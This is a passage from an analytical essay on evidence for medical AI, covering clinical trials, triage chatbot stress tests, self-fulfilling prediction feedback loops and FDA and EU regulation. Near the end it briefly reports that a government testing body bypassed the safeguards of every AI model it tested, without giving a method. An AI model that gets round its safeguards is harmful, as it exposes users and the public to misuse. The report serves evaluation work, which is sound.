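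Stored cases come from the hospital's past equipment and patients, so the hospital has to keep adding recent ones. They also can't show how doctors will respond to the new version of the AI. If it marks more areas on each image, for example, doctors may start to ignore the marks, and the hospital will learn this only by watching what they do after the update.

### How much each case shows about trials

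Of the five cases, only the colonoscopy systems had passed randomised trials, and the evidence that their performance dropped is the weakest. The other four cases show that a system that was accurate in one setting can be less accurate in a new one. They don't show how often good trial results fail to hold in new settings, but a trial would not have stopped the upgrade from affecting Mia or the pandemic from affecting Epic's model.

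| Case | Best earlier evidence | What changed | What researchers or staff found | Evidence of a real drop | Had it passed an outcome trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, GI Genius | Randomised trials | Routine practice instead of trials | No clear gain at Stanford, 4.9-point gain at the VA | Weak | Yes, on a surrogate endpoint |
| Google's retinal system, Thailand | Retrospective accuracy test | Lighting, workload, internet | More than a fifth of images rejected | Strong for usable results, none for accuracy | No |
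| Seven retinal systems, US veterans | Accuracy studies | Pupil drops, image quality, referral rule | Sensitivity of 51% to 86% | Moderate, with several possible causes | None cited |
| Mia, Aberdeen | Retrospective accuracy tests | Machine model, then its software | 48.3% recall at the preset threshold; recall roughly tripled after the upgrade | Strong, with a clear cause | No |
| Epic's sepsis model, Michigan | No published outcome trial | Patients during COVID-19 | Too many false alarms, model switched off | Moderate, without published rates | No |

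## Whether robustness and subgroup tests can replace outcome trials

Whether an AI system helps patients depends on what happens after it gives its answer. Patients might therefore do no better even if nobody can make the system fail and it works equally well in every group and on each hospital's own images. A developer might still propose to skip outcome trials, because testing a system on stored images, as researchers did with Mia in Aberdeen, costs far less than a randomised trial and puts no patient at risk.

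### From a correct output to a better outcome

For a correct output to help a patient, someone has to see it in time, believe it and act on it, and the treatment has to work. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(helped) = P(correct) × P(seen) × P(believed) × P(acted on) × P(treatment works)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. Suppose a hospital has an alarm for patients whose condition is about to worsen. No adversarial test can make it fail, and its sensitivity is 90% in every subgroup. Take 1,000 patients whose decline staff would otherwise have overlooked, and some invented rates for the later steps:

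| Step | Share who pass it | Patients left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | 90% | 900 |
| Someone sees it in time | 70% | 630 |
| They believe it | 50% | 315 |
| They change the treatment | 80% | 252 |
| The new treatment prevents harm | 20% | 50 |

Raising the alarm's sensitivity to 99% would help about five more patients. If staff believed 75% of the correct alarms they saw instead of 50%, about 25 more would benefit. A robustness test covers only the first row. It also leaves out patients who are treated unnecessarily because of false alarms, and harm to them could cancel out the benefit to the 50 who benefit. If night staff see only 35% of alarms in time, half as many patients benefit at night, even though the alarm is equally sensitive at any hour.

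An improvement at any of these steps may not lead to an improvement at the next. Penda's officers wrote better notes, but treatment failures did not measurably fall. Patients treated with the Hypotension Prediction Index spent less time in hypotension but had no clear reduction in kidney injury.

### A cataract system in new clinics

CC-Cruiser, a program developed at Sun Yat-sen University in China, diagnoses childhood cataracts from photographs of the eye and recommends treatment. In 2017 its developers reported that it did as well as individual ophthalmologists. A randomised trial then enrolled 350 children at five Chinese eye clinics. CC-Cruiser diagnosed cataracts with 87.4% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for senior consultants. Its treatment decisions were right 70.8% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the consultants. Patients were satisfied with CC-Cruiser mainly because it took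 less than three minutes instead of more than eight, so their satisfaction would have been a poor measure of its accuracy.

Genin and Grote describe this as a failure to replicate an AI advantage. But the 2017 summary claimed only that the system equalled the doctors, and the trial's senior consultants may have been harder to match than those doctors.

The trial is also weaker evidence for outcome trials than it seems. Its primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy, and CC-Cruiser replaced the doctors, so the trial did not test whether anyone would see, believe or act on CC-Cruiser's advice. *Improving the Generalizability of Infantile Cataracts Detection* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple explanation for the result. The developers had trained CC-Cruiser on 886 images from a single eye centre, and it performed worse on images from four other clinics. A test on stored images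 from those clinics could have found the problem without a trial. The case is therefore a reason not to trust a developer's own early tests, but it is little evidence against thorough testing at each new site.

### Chatbots alone and with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the later steps. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical situations. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 answers from each group,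 and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred because users often left out facts the model needed. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

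The second drop occurred because users did not reliably pick out the right suggestion. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone choosing at random from the model's suggestions. Some of the drop occurred because a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition.

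The gap between the models alone and their users was narrower for choosing the right level of care, with the models right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Testing the models alone would have suggested that chatbots would help people recognise what was wrong, even though people did better without them.

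The researchers also tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants. The first was medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions. Models scored above 80% on some of these topics while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right. The second was having GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated users chose the right care 57.3% of the time, but their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's.

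Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. They may also be better at drawing out missing facts, which would fix the first drop. But the participants were not ill, and the study measured their decisions rather than their health. Even if a chatbot closed the whole gap, researchers would still need evidence that its users acted on its advice and recovered more often.

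### Alerts that change little

With trained staff, the later steps can still fail. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reviewed 54 randomised trials and classed 40 as positive. Results were more mixed for the 15 systems that predicted events or advised clinicians. The review counts 11 of these trials as positive, but its totals for the group add up to 16, and its descriptions of the individual trials suggest that only about eight were clear successes. The disappointing trials it describes, including one it classes with pattern-recognition systems, show where the benefit was lost:

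| Setting | What the AI did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5,242 emergency calls in Denmark | Detected 85% of cardiac arrests | Dispatchers recognised 93.7% with alerts and 90.5% without, a gap that chance could explain |
| 288,832 clinical interactions in the US | Found 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses | Clinicians accepted 22.1% of alerts, and later quality measures did not improve |
| 5,071 surgical patients in the US | Gave clinicians risk scores | Clinicians did not predict complications significantly better |
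| 5,054 patients in the US | Prompted staff about HPV vaccination | 2.3% completed vaccination with the prompts and 2.2% without |

The Danish dispatchers often disregarded the alerts, but they also had little room to improve. They already recognised nine in ten cardiac arrests, so the AI could help only with the rest. A sensitivity of 85% does not show how many of the missed arrests the AI would catch.

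Ceccarelli and colleagues noticed that the disappointing systems interrupted clinicians or showed them an extra score and left them to respond, while the successful ones tended to be part of the normal workflow. For example, when a hospital combined reminders with an AI that identified cancer patients whose doctors should discuss their wishes with them, documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Fitting into the workflow is a plausible explanation for the difference, but Ceccarelli and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results.

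One apparent exception is DeepCARS, a system made by the Korean company VUNO that uses four routine vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals before and after staff began to see its alerts. Staff did not have to respond to the alerts, and the hospitals hired no extra staff. Even so, cardiac arrests were 21% less common afterwards, and deaths were 15% less common.

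The study was not randomised, and several of its authors work for VUNO. The main analysis also did not adjust for the calendar year, so other improvements over time could explain part of the difference. When the researchers compared similar patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still clearly lower, but the fall in cardiac arrests was no longer significant.

A randomised trial of the same software should help to settle this. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the trial's protocol, says that four other Korean hospitals switched to DeepCARS in a random order and that results are due in 2027. It also describes two earlier trials of warning systems. In one, passively displaying AI risk scores did not improve outcomes. The other reported fewer deaths, but largely in the environment where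 its system had been developed. The new trial's sample size was chosen to detect a 40% reduction in cardiac arrests, so it could easily miss a real reduction of 21%.

### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how well it told people when to seek care, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. For each of these 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health had to choose A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now).

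The test used a factorial design, which tries every combination of several factors. It varied the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether the patient repeated a remark such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each vignette, or 960 responses in all. To measure the effect of the friend's remark, researchers compare the eight versions that include it with the eight that do not. Race, sex and obstacles are balanced between the two halves, so their average effects cancel out. Every response contributes to all four comparisons, whereas four separate experiments of the same precision would need four times as many responses in total.

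In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of care were both reasonable, the remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all changes that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range.

The results for race were inconclusive. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the true rate for Black patients could plausibly have been anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for White patients to 14 points higher. In one version of a diabetic emergency, it made this error for four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

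#### What the 52% refers to

The result that drew the most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It did so in 33 of 64 responses, which came from four vignettes in 16 versions each. But the vignettes covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

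The 64 responses were not independent, because changing a patient's race or sex gives almost no new information about how the system handles other diseases. If they had been, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. When the researchers tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 17%. Neither this rate nor the rate for the 64 responses alone estimates how often the system fails in real emergencies, because the researchers did not choose the conditions according to how often they occur.

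The rate also depends on how researchers ask the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the four emergency vignettes to six other models in four formats:

| | Answer with one letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% under-triaged | 35% under-triaged |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% under-triaged | 50% under-triaged |

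In the bottom right cell, every answer marked as too low got a C. The models had typically told patients to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood test was abnormal or their symptoms got worse. Neither C nor D captures that advice well. A doctor who checked a small sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly needed emergency care. Ramaswamy and colleagues think no experienced clinician would delay in such a case. Excluding the disputed asthma vignettes lowers ChatGPT Health's error rate to 5 of 32, or 16%.

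Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. They also accept that different formats may change a model's advice as well as its score. Their results undermine the use of 52% as a general failure rate, but ChatGPT Health still gave the 33 answers, including five that told someone with ketoacidosis to wait.

Their criticism applies less to another finding. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. This failure doesn't depend on whether the right answer was C or D.

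#### From wrong advice to harm

The stress test had no users, so it cannot show how many people ChatGPT Health has harmed. That number depends on how many people with an emergency consult it, what they would have done otherwise, whether they follow its advice and whether any resulting delay injures them. It might even do more good than harm if it persuades more people to go to hospital than to wait.

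Studies of other triage tools with real patients suggest that these later steps matter. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% but no reported serious harm that researchers attributed to the tools. But the studies were small. The 2% figure comes from 581 assessments, and by the rule of three, finding no serious harm in that many would be compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 190. People may also often ignore a tool's advice, whether it is good or bad. In one study in the review, 53% of patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

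### When using a model changes its apparent accuracy

Once doctors start using a model, checking whether its predictions come true is not a reliable substitute for a trial, because acting on a prediction can change whether it comes true.

#### Harm that makes a model look better

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine models that harm patients while remaining accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. If the model puts patients who have had a stem-cell transplant below that limit, they no longer get the machine and more of them die. The new deaths then seem to confirm the prediction.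 Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it.

Some invented numbers show how this affects the usual measure of accuracy. Suppose a model predicts death for everyone in group A and survival for everyone in group B, with 100 patients in each. At first, all 200 receive a treatment. The hospital then starts withholding it from group A:

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld from group A |
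|---|---|---|
| Deaths in group A | 70 | 90 |
| Deaths in group B | 30 | 30 |
| Share of deaths the model predicted | 70% | 75% |
| Share of survivors the model predicted | 70% | 88% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The AUC rises even though 20 more patients die. Checking each group separately would not reveal the harm either, because the prediction is now right for 90% of group A instead of 70%. If the model had given a numerical risk of 70%, a hospital could notice that the death rate was now higher than predicted. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new deaths, the model would predict a 90% risk for group A and appear well calibrated again. A trial that randomly assigned patients to decisions with or without the model would count the 20 extra deaths as harm.

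Doctors can lose the chance to learn whether a prediction was correct even when it does not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient a model marks as hopeless, and the patient dies. Even if the patient would have died with treatment, neither the doctors nor the model's developers can find out whether the model was right.

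#### Benefit that makes a model look worse

The opposite can also happen, as Lenert and colleagues warned in 2019. Just as a sepsis alarm counts as false when staff prevent the sepsis, a good cardiac arrest warning can look poor. Suppose 100 patients would have a cardiac arrest without help. The system flags 80 of them, along with 320 patients who were never in danger, and staff prevent half of the 80 arrests:

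| | Alerts hidden from staff | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 100 | 60 |
| Arrests that followed an alert | 80 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts followed by an arrest | 20% | 10% |

The system prevents 40 cardiac arrests, but both measures of its accuracy fall. If staff prevented every arrest it flagged, its recorded sensitivity would be zero. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a system that was saving lives.

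Hiding the alerts from doctors for a while gives a fair measure of accuracy, because the predictions can't influence treatment. But a hospital can't learn this way whether showing the alerts would help patients. For that, it has to compare patients whose doctors see the alerts with similar patients whose doctors don't, preferably in a randomised trial.

### What a failed test can settle

A failed test is a better reason to skip an outcome trial than a passed one. Helping a patient takes several steps, and the chance that all of them succeed can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. If an alarm detects only 5% of the patients who need help, it can help at most 5% of them, even if staff respond perfectly. A hospital that needs a higher figure can reject the alarm without running a trial. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that patients will benefit, because any later step can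 still reduce the benefit to almost nothing.

This argument works only if the failure would matter in use. The emergency vignettes show that a result can depend on the answer format and on a disputed standard. A system that fails on inputs nobody will send may also still help patients. A tester who wants to rule out a system should therefore show that the failure could plausibly occur in use and that the people using the system are unlikely to catch it.

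Some failures are serious enough that developers should fix them without waiting for a trial to measure the harm. Researchers can justify a trial only if they are genuinely unsure whether patients will do better with the system. Once they know that normal blood test results can stop OpenAI's crisis-line banner from appearing to a suicidal person, they have no good reason to enrol suicidal people to see how many come to harm. OpenAI should fix the banner before any trial. The same is true of a chatbot that recommends thalidomide to a pregnant woman when someone tampers with her message.

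Testers can also look for such failures in many systems at once without involving patients. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used written messages containing all the facts needed to judge their urgency. The chatbots underrated the urgency of emergencies 23 times, each time with high confidence. They gave high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so a user could not have spotted the dangerous answers by their confidence. Testing is also faster. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their main results in three days, whereas the DeepCARS trial recruited patients for a year and will not report until 2027.

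Tests of accuracy can sometimes also show that a system is good enough. Let r be the chance that a correct output leads to a better outcome, and suppose it is the same whether the output comes from an AI or a person. If the AI finds a share s₁ of the cases and the person finds s₀, the difference in the share of patients helped is

r(s₁ − s₀)

If researchers have established r, they need to measure only the two detection rates. Screening for diabetic eye disease comes close to this. When an AI sorts the photographs first, a patient it flags still goes to a human grader, and any treatment is the same as before. If the AI catches the same cases as the human who used to sort them, and its false alarms do not overload the graders, patients should do about as well as before. A hospital could reasonably rely on a large accuracy study like Rudnicka's for that use. An accuracy study would not be enough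 for a chatbot that replaces a search engine, because people may respond to the two differently.

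## What medical regulators ask for

In the United States, most medical AI reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. The reasoning is that if the new device does the same job about as well as the older one, patients should do about as well too. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to 2023, found that 668 (96.7%) took this route. Another 20 took the De Novo route for new kinds of device, where the company has to show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. Only three went through premarket approval, the fullest review, which requires clinical evidence.

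The equivalence argument works if the older device helps patients and if doctors respond to the new one in the same way. But a new device can be cleared this way even if no trial has shown that the older one helps. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that many of the older devices lack rigorous validation, so the missing evidence carries over from one generation of devices to the next. Small losses in sensitivity could also add up. If reviewers tolerated a drop of two percentage points each time, a device five steps from the original might detect 80% of cases where the original detected 90%.

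### What the FDA's draft guidance recommends

The FDA gives its most detailed account of the evidence it wants in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft from January 2025. Even a final version would only make recommendations. The FDA made finalising it a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027. It was still a draft in early December 2026.

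Under the draft, evidence can come from laboratory tests, studies of clinical performance, patient-outcome studies "or some combination thereof", depending on the device. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the AI. This tests doctors and software together, but it does not show whether patients do better.

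The draft is more specific about subgroups. It recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, and by users' skill where relevant. Test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and the draft suggests at least three geographically diverse American sites. A subgroup needs to be large enough for a statistically reliable result only if the company makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" of patients are enough.

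That can leave very little information. Among those of the 691 devices whose documents gave a sample size, the median was 300. If a tenth of 300 people belong to a minority group and a third of that group have the disease, the group has only 10 cases. An AI that detects nine of them could plausibly have a true sensitivity in that group anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The draft also recommends stress tests for reasonably foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use, where the risk justifies them. For deliberate attacks, its cybersecurity guidance lists two tests as a minimum: fuzz testing, in which testers feed the software malformed data to see whether it malfunctions, and penetration testing, in which they try to break into the system. A company could do both without searching for a normal-looking mammogram that causes the model to make an error.

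In its draft, the FDA lists adversarial attacks among the risks, under the name "model evasion", and wants companies to explain how their tests address the model's risks. A reviewer could therefore ask for a true adversarial test. The FDA also suggests training models on attacks, but warns that this may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, as Mouton and colleagues found with tissue images.

For 510(k) devices, the FDA generally does not require a plan for monitoring performance after sale, though it may require one under the other two routes. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect a decline, but the request imposed no new duties.

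### Permission for future changes

A company can ask the FDA to authorise certain software changes before it makes them. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the company submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, the tests that each new version must pass, and the risks involved. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

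For example, the maker of a mammography AI might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and promise to release the new version only if its sensitivity and specificity stay above specified levels on a fixed set of images. This is a practical way to handle frequent updates. But if the first version had passed an outcome trial, doctors would be applying the trial's result to later versions based only on accuracy tests, as with Transpara 2.1.

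### European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation of every device, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses clinical data on the device's safety, performance and benefit. Under Article 61, the manufacturer must specify and justify how much clinical evidence the device needs. New clinical investigations are compulsory mainly for implants and devices in the highest risk class, with exceptions. The manufacturer may rely on non-clinical tests alone if it can justify why clinical data would not be appropriate.

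The Regulation counts outcomes related to diagnosis as a clinical benefit. A company that sells diagnostic AI can therefore argue that a more accurate diagnosis is itself the benefit, without showing that patients live longer or feel better. The European Commission proposed a reform of the Regulation in December 2025, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal in its vote, which does not itself change the law.

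The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a more direct legal requirement for resistance to adversarial attacks than anything in the FDA's draft. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many AI medical devices, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must have protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not prescribe a test or a success rate.

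The Act also requires test data that represent the people hospitals will use the system on, and instructions that state how well it performs for specific groups where appropriate. It does not require a trial showing that the system improves patient outcomes.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, according to a summary by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). They will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 and to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, from 2 December 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

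### Three devices out of 1,357

The count of devices with outcome evidence comes from *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a paper in *PLOS Digital Health*. Its lead author is at the University of Toronto, and several co-authors belong to a research group at MIT. It covers AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Youn later counted 1,430 by the end of that year. The researchers searched the medical literature for outcome studies. They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and looked for publications from those trials.

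| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, although its breakdown lists four as retrospective. Of the 34, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate as the primary endpoint. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 trials had 500 or fewer participants. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

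The count of three is best read as a minimum, because the search could miss trials that the FDA's pages do not mention and companies may have unpublished studies. The definition is also strict. For example, it would exclude the randomised trials of GI Genius because finding more polyps is a surrogate endpoint. The paper therefore shows that public evidence on outcomes is rare, but it does not show that the other 1,354 devices fail to help patients. It also does not compare these devices with ones that do not use AI, which may have the same gap.

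AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes the researchers as saying that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". The agency also receives reports that doctors cannot see.

#### Little public information on subgroups

Only nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis. Five reported results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity and none by language. Trials often excluded pregnant women and people who did not speak English, and almost all excluded children.

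*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices and found demographic information about study participants for 31 (4.5%) and some assessment of bias for 60 (8.7%). Knowing that half the participants were women does not show whether a device worked equally well for them, so hospitals can use these summaries to check performance by group for fewer than 4.5% of the devices.

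Many devices have no public clinical study to break down by subgroup. RAPS (2025), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists, described a study of 903 devices, of which only 505 (55.9%) had clinical performance studies available when the FDA cleared them. The FDA may have seen data that its summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing between products can't use that data.

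### Should companies have to run trials before sale?

The main argument for requiring more trials is that companies have little reason to run them voluntarily. A trial costs money and might show that the product does not work. American insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, and investors reward startups for getting clearance.

Recalls are another argument for clinical validation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study in which 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved products without clinical validation.

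These recalls support outcome trials less than they seem to. Products without validation are common, so they would account for many recalls even if validation made no difference. The most frequent causes of recall were errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a good accuracy study could often find before sale without an outcome trial.

The arguments against requiring outcome trials before sale are cost, delay and the speed at which software changes. MASAI's results on interval cancers appeared nearly five years after the trial began, when a newer version of the software was already on sale. If regulators had required those results before sale, hospitals would have waited that long for a system that reduces radiologists' workload.

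In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

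The researchers behind the count of 1,357 do not want every outcome trial to come before sale either. They propose three stages:

1. Before clearance, a company would test its device on stored data from diverse patients and report their demographics.
2. Around the time of clearance, it would study at least 500 patients in ordinary clinical work, with safety and usability as endpoints.
3. After clearance, it would run an outcome trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and planned subgroup analyses.

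The order makes sense because the cheapest tests come first and can stop a bad device early. But 2,000 patients are too few for many devices. With 1,000 in each arm, a trial has 80% power to detect a fall in the rate of bad outcomes from 30% to about 24%, or from 2% to about 0.6%. The second is a 70% reduction, which few AI tools are likely to achieve, and even the much larger Penda trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Comparisons between subgroups would have even less power. Companies could meet a fixed minimum with inconclusive trials, so regulators should set the size according to how common the outcome is.

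A random roll-out, like the Veterans Health Administration's for GI Genius, avoids much of the delay. Regulators could encourage this for other devices that reach hospitals gradually. They would have to make continued sale or payment depend on the results, because a company already selling its product has little to gain from a trial that might go badly.

### Where regulators accept one kind of evidence without another

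| | Patient outcomes | Subgroups | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 510(k) | Usually no trial needed | Analysis recommended in draft guidance | Legal security duties for connected devices; fuzz and penetration tests recommended |
| US, De Novo and premarket approval | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, not always from an outcome trial | As for 510(k) | As for 510(k) |
| EU, Medical Device Regulation | Clinical evaluation, seldom an outcome trial | Evidence must suit the intended patients | General duty of IT security |
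| EU, AI Act (devices from August 2028) | No trial needed | Representative test data; results by group where appropriate | Protection against adversarial inputs where appropriate |

None of these regimes accepts a good outcome trial as a replacement for subgroup analysis or security testing. American and European regulators do often accept accuracy studies in place of evidence that patients do better, and they don't always require an earlier trial showing that acting on the same output helps patients. A company with a trial result like MASAI's would still have to meet the FDA's security requirements for a connected device, while a competitor could sell a product backed by accuracy data but no outcome trial.

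## What evidence should count when certifying general AI systems

American and European rules for medical devices both start from a device's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and patients for which a regulator authorises it. A general AI model has no single intended use. In health research alone, GPT-4o has checked clinical officers' notes in Nairobi, answered British volunteers' questions about imaginary symptoms, and elaborated on blood tests that Omar and colleagues had made up. Other people used the same model to write code and cover letters.

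A company that builds a general model into a product for one purpose can still test that product as Penda did, with an endpoint and a comparison group. Certification is a formal decision by a regulator or auditor that people may use a system for a stated purpose. The general model itself is harder to certify because nobody has stated its purpose, and its developer releases it before anyone knows everything people will do with it.

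### Where the comparison with medical devices breaks down

A trial needs a primary endpoint, and nobody has agreed on one for a general model. A certifier could average the model's effects across all its uses, weighting each use by its share of the model's work, as a trial does with groups of patients. But the effects might include minutes saved by a programmer, treatment failures avoided, and money lost to better-written fraud, so someone would have to decide how many minutes are worth one treatment failure. The weights would also change every time people found a new use. The certifier could instead run a separate trial for each use, but 100 trials the size of Penda's would need more than 900,000 participants.

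General models also change faster than medical devices. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 by early September 2026, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Even a trial as short as Penda's, which took about three months, could finish after its model had been replaced.

Every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose that each of 100,000 clinics has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious software failure on any given day. If the clinics use different programs that fail independently, about 100 of them will have a failure every day, and the problem will soon be obvious. If they all use one model, and some rare event makes every copy fail at once, all 100,000 clinics will have a failure on about one day in 1,000, and none will on the other days. The average failure rate is the same, but there is about a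 90% chance that no failures will occur during a 100-day trial of the shared model.

Attackers have much easier access to a general model than to a hospital's mammography program, since anyone with an account can try to misuse it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The safeguards had improved between model generations, and the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around them rose from minutes to several hours. The extra time would discourage a casual user but not a determined one. If 100 people try independently and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds and can then publish the method is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

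Some harms that worry regulators are too rare or too large for a trial to measure. If a model had a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that killed 10,000 people, it would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, but a count of its victims would be zero in 99 years out of 100.

### How long a test would have to run

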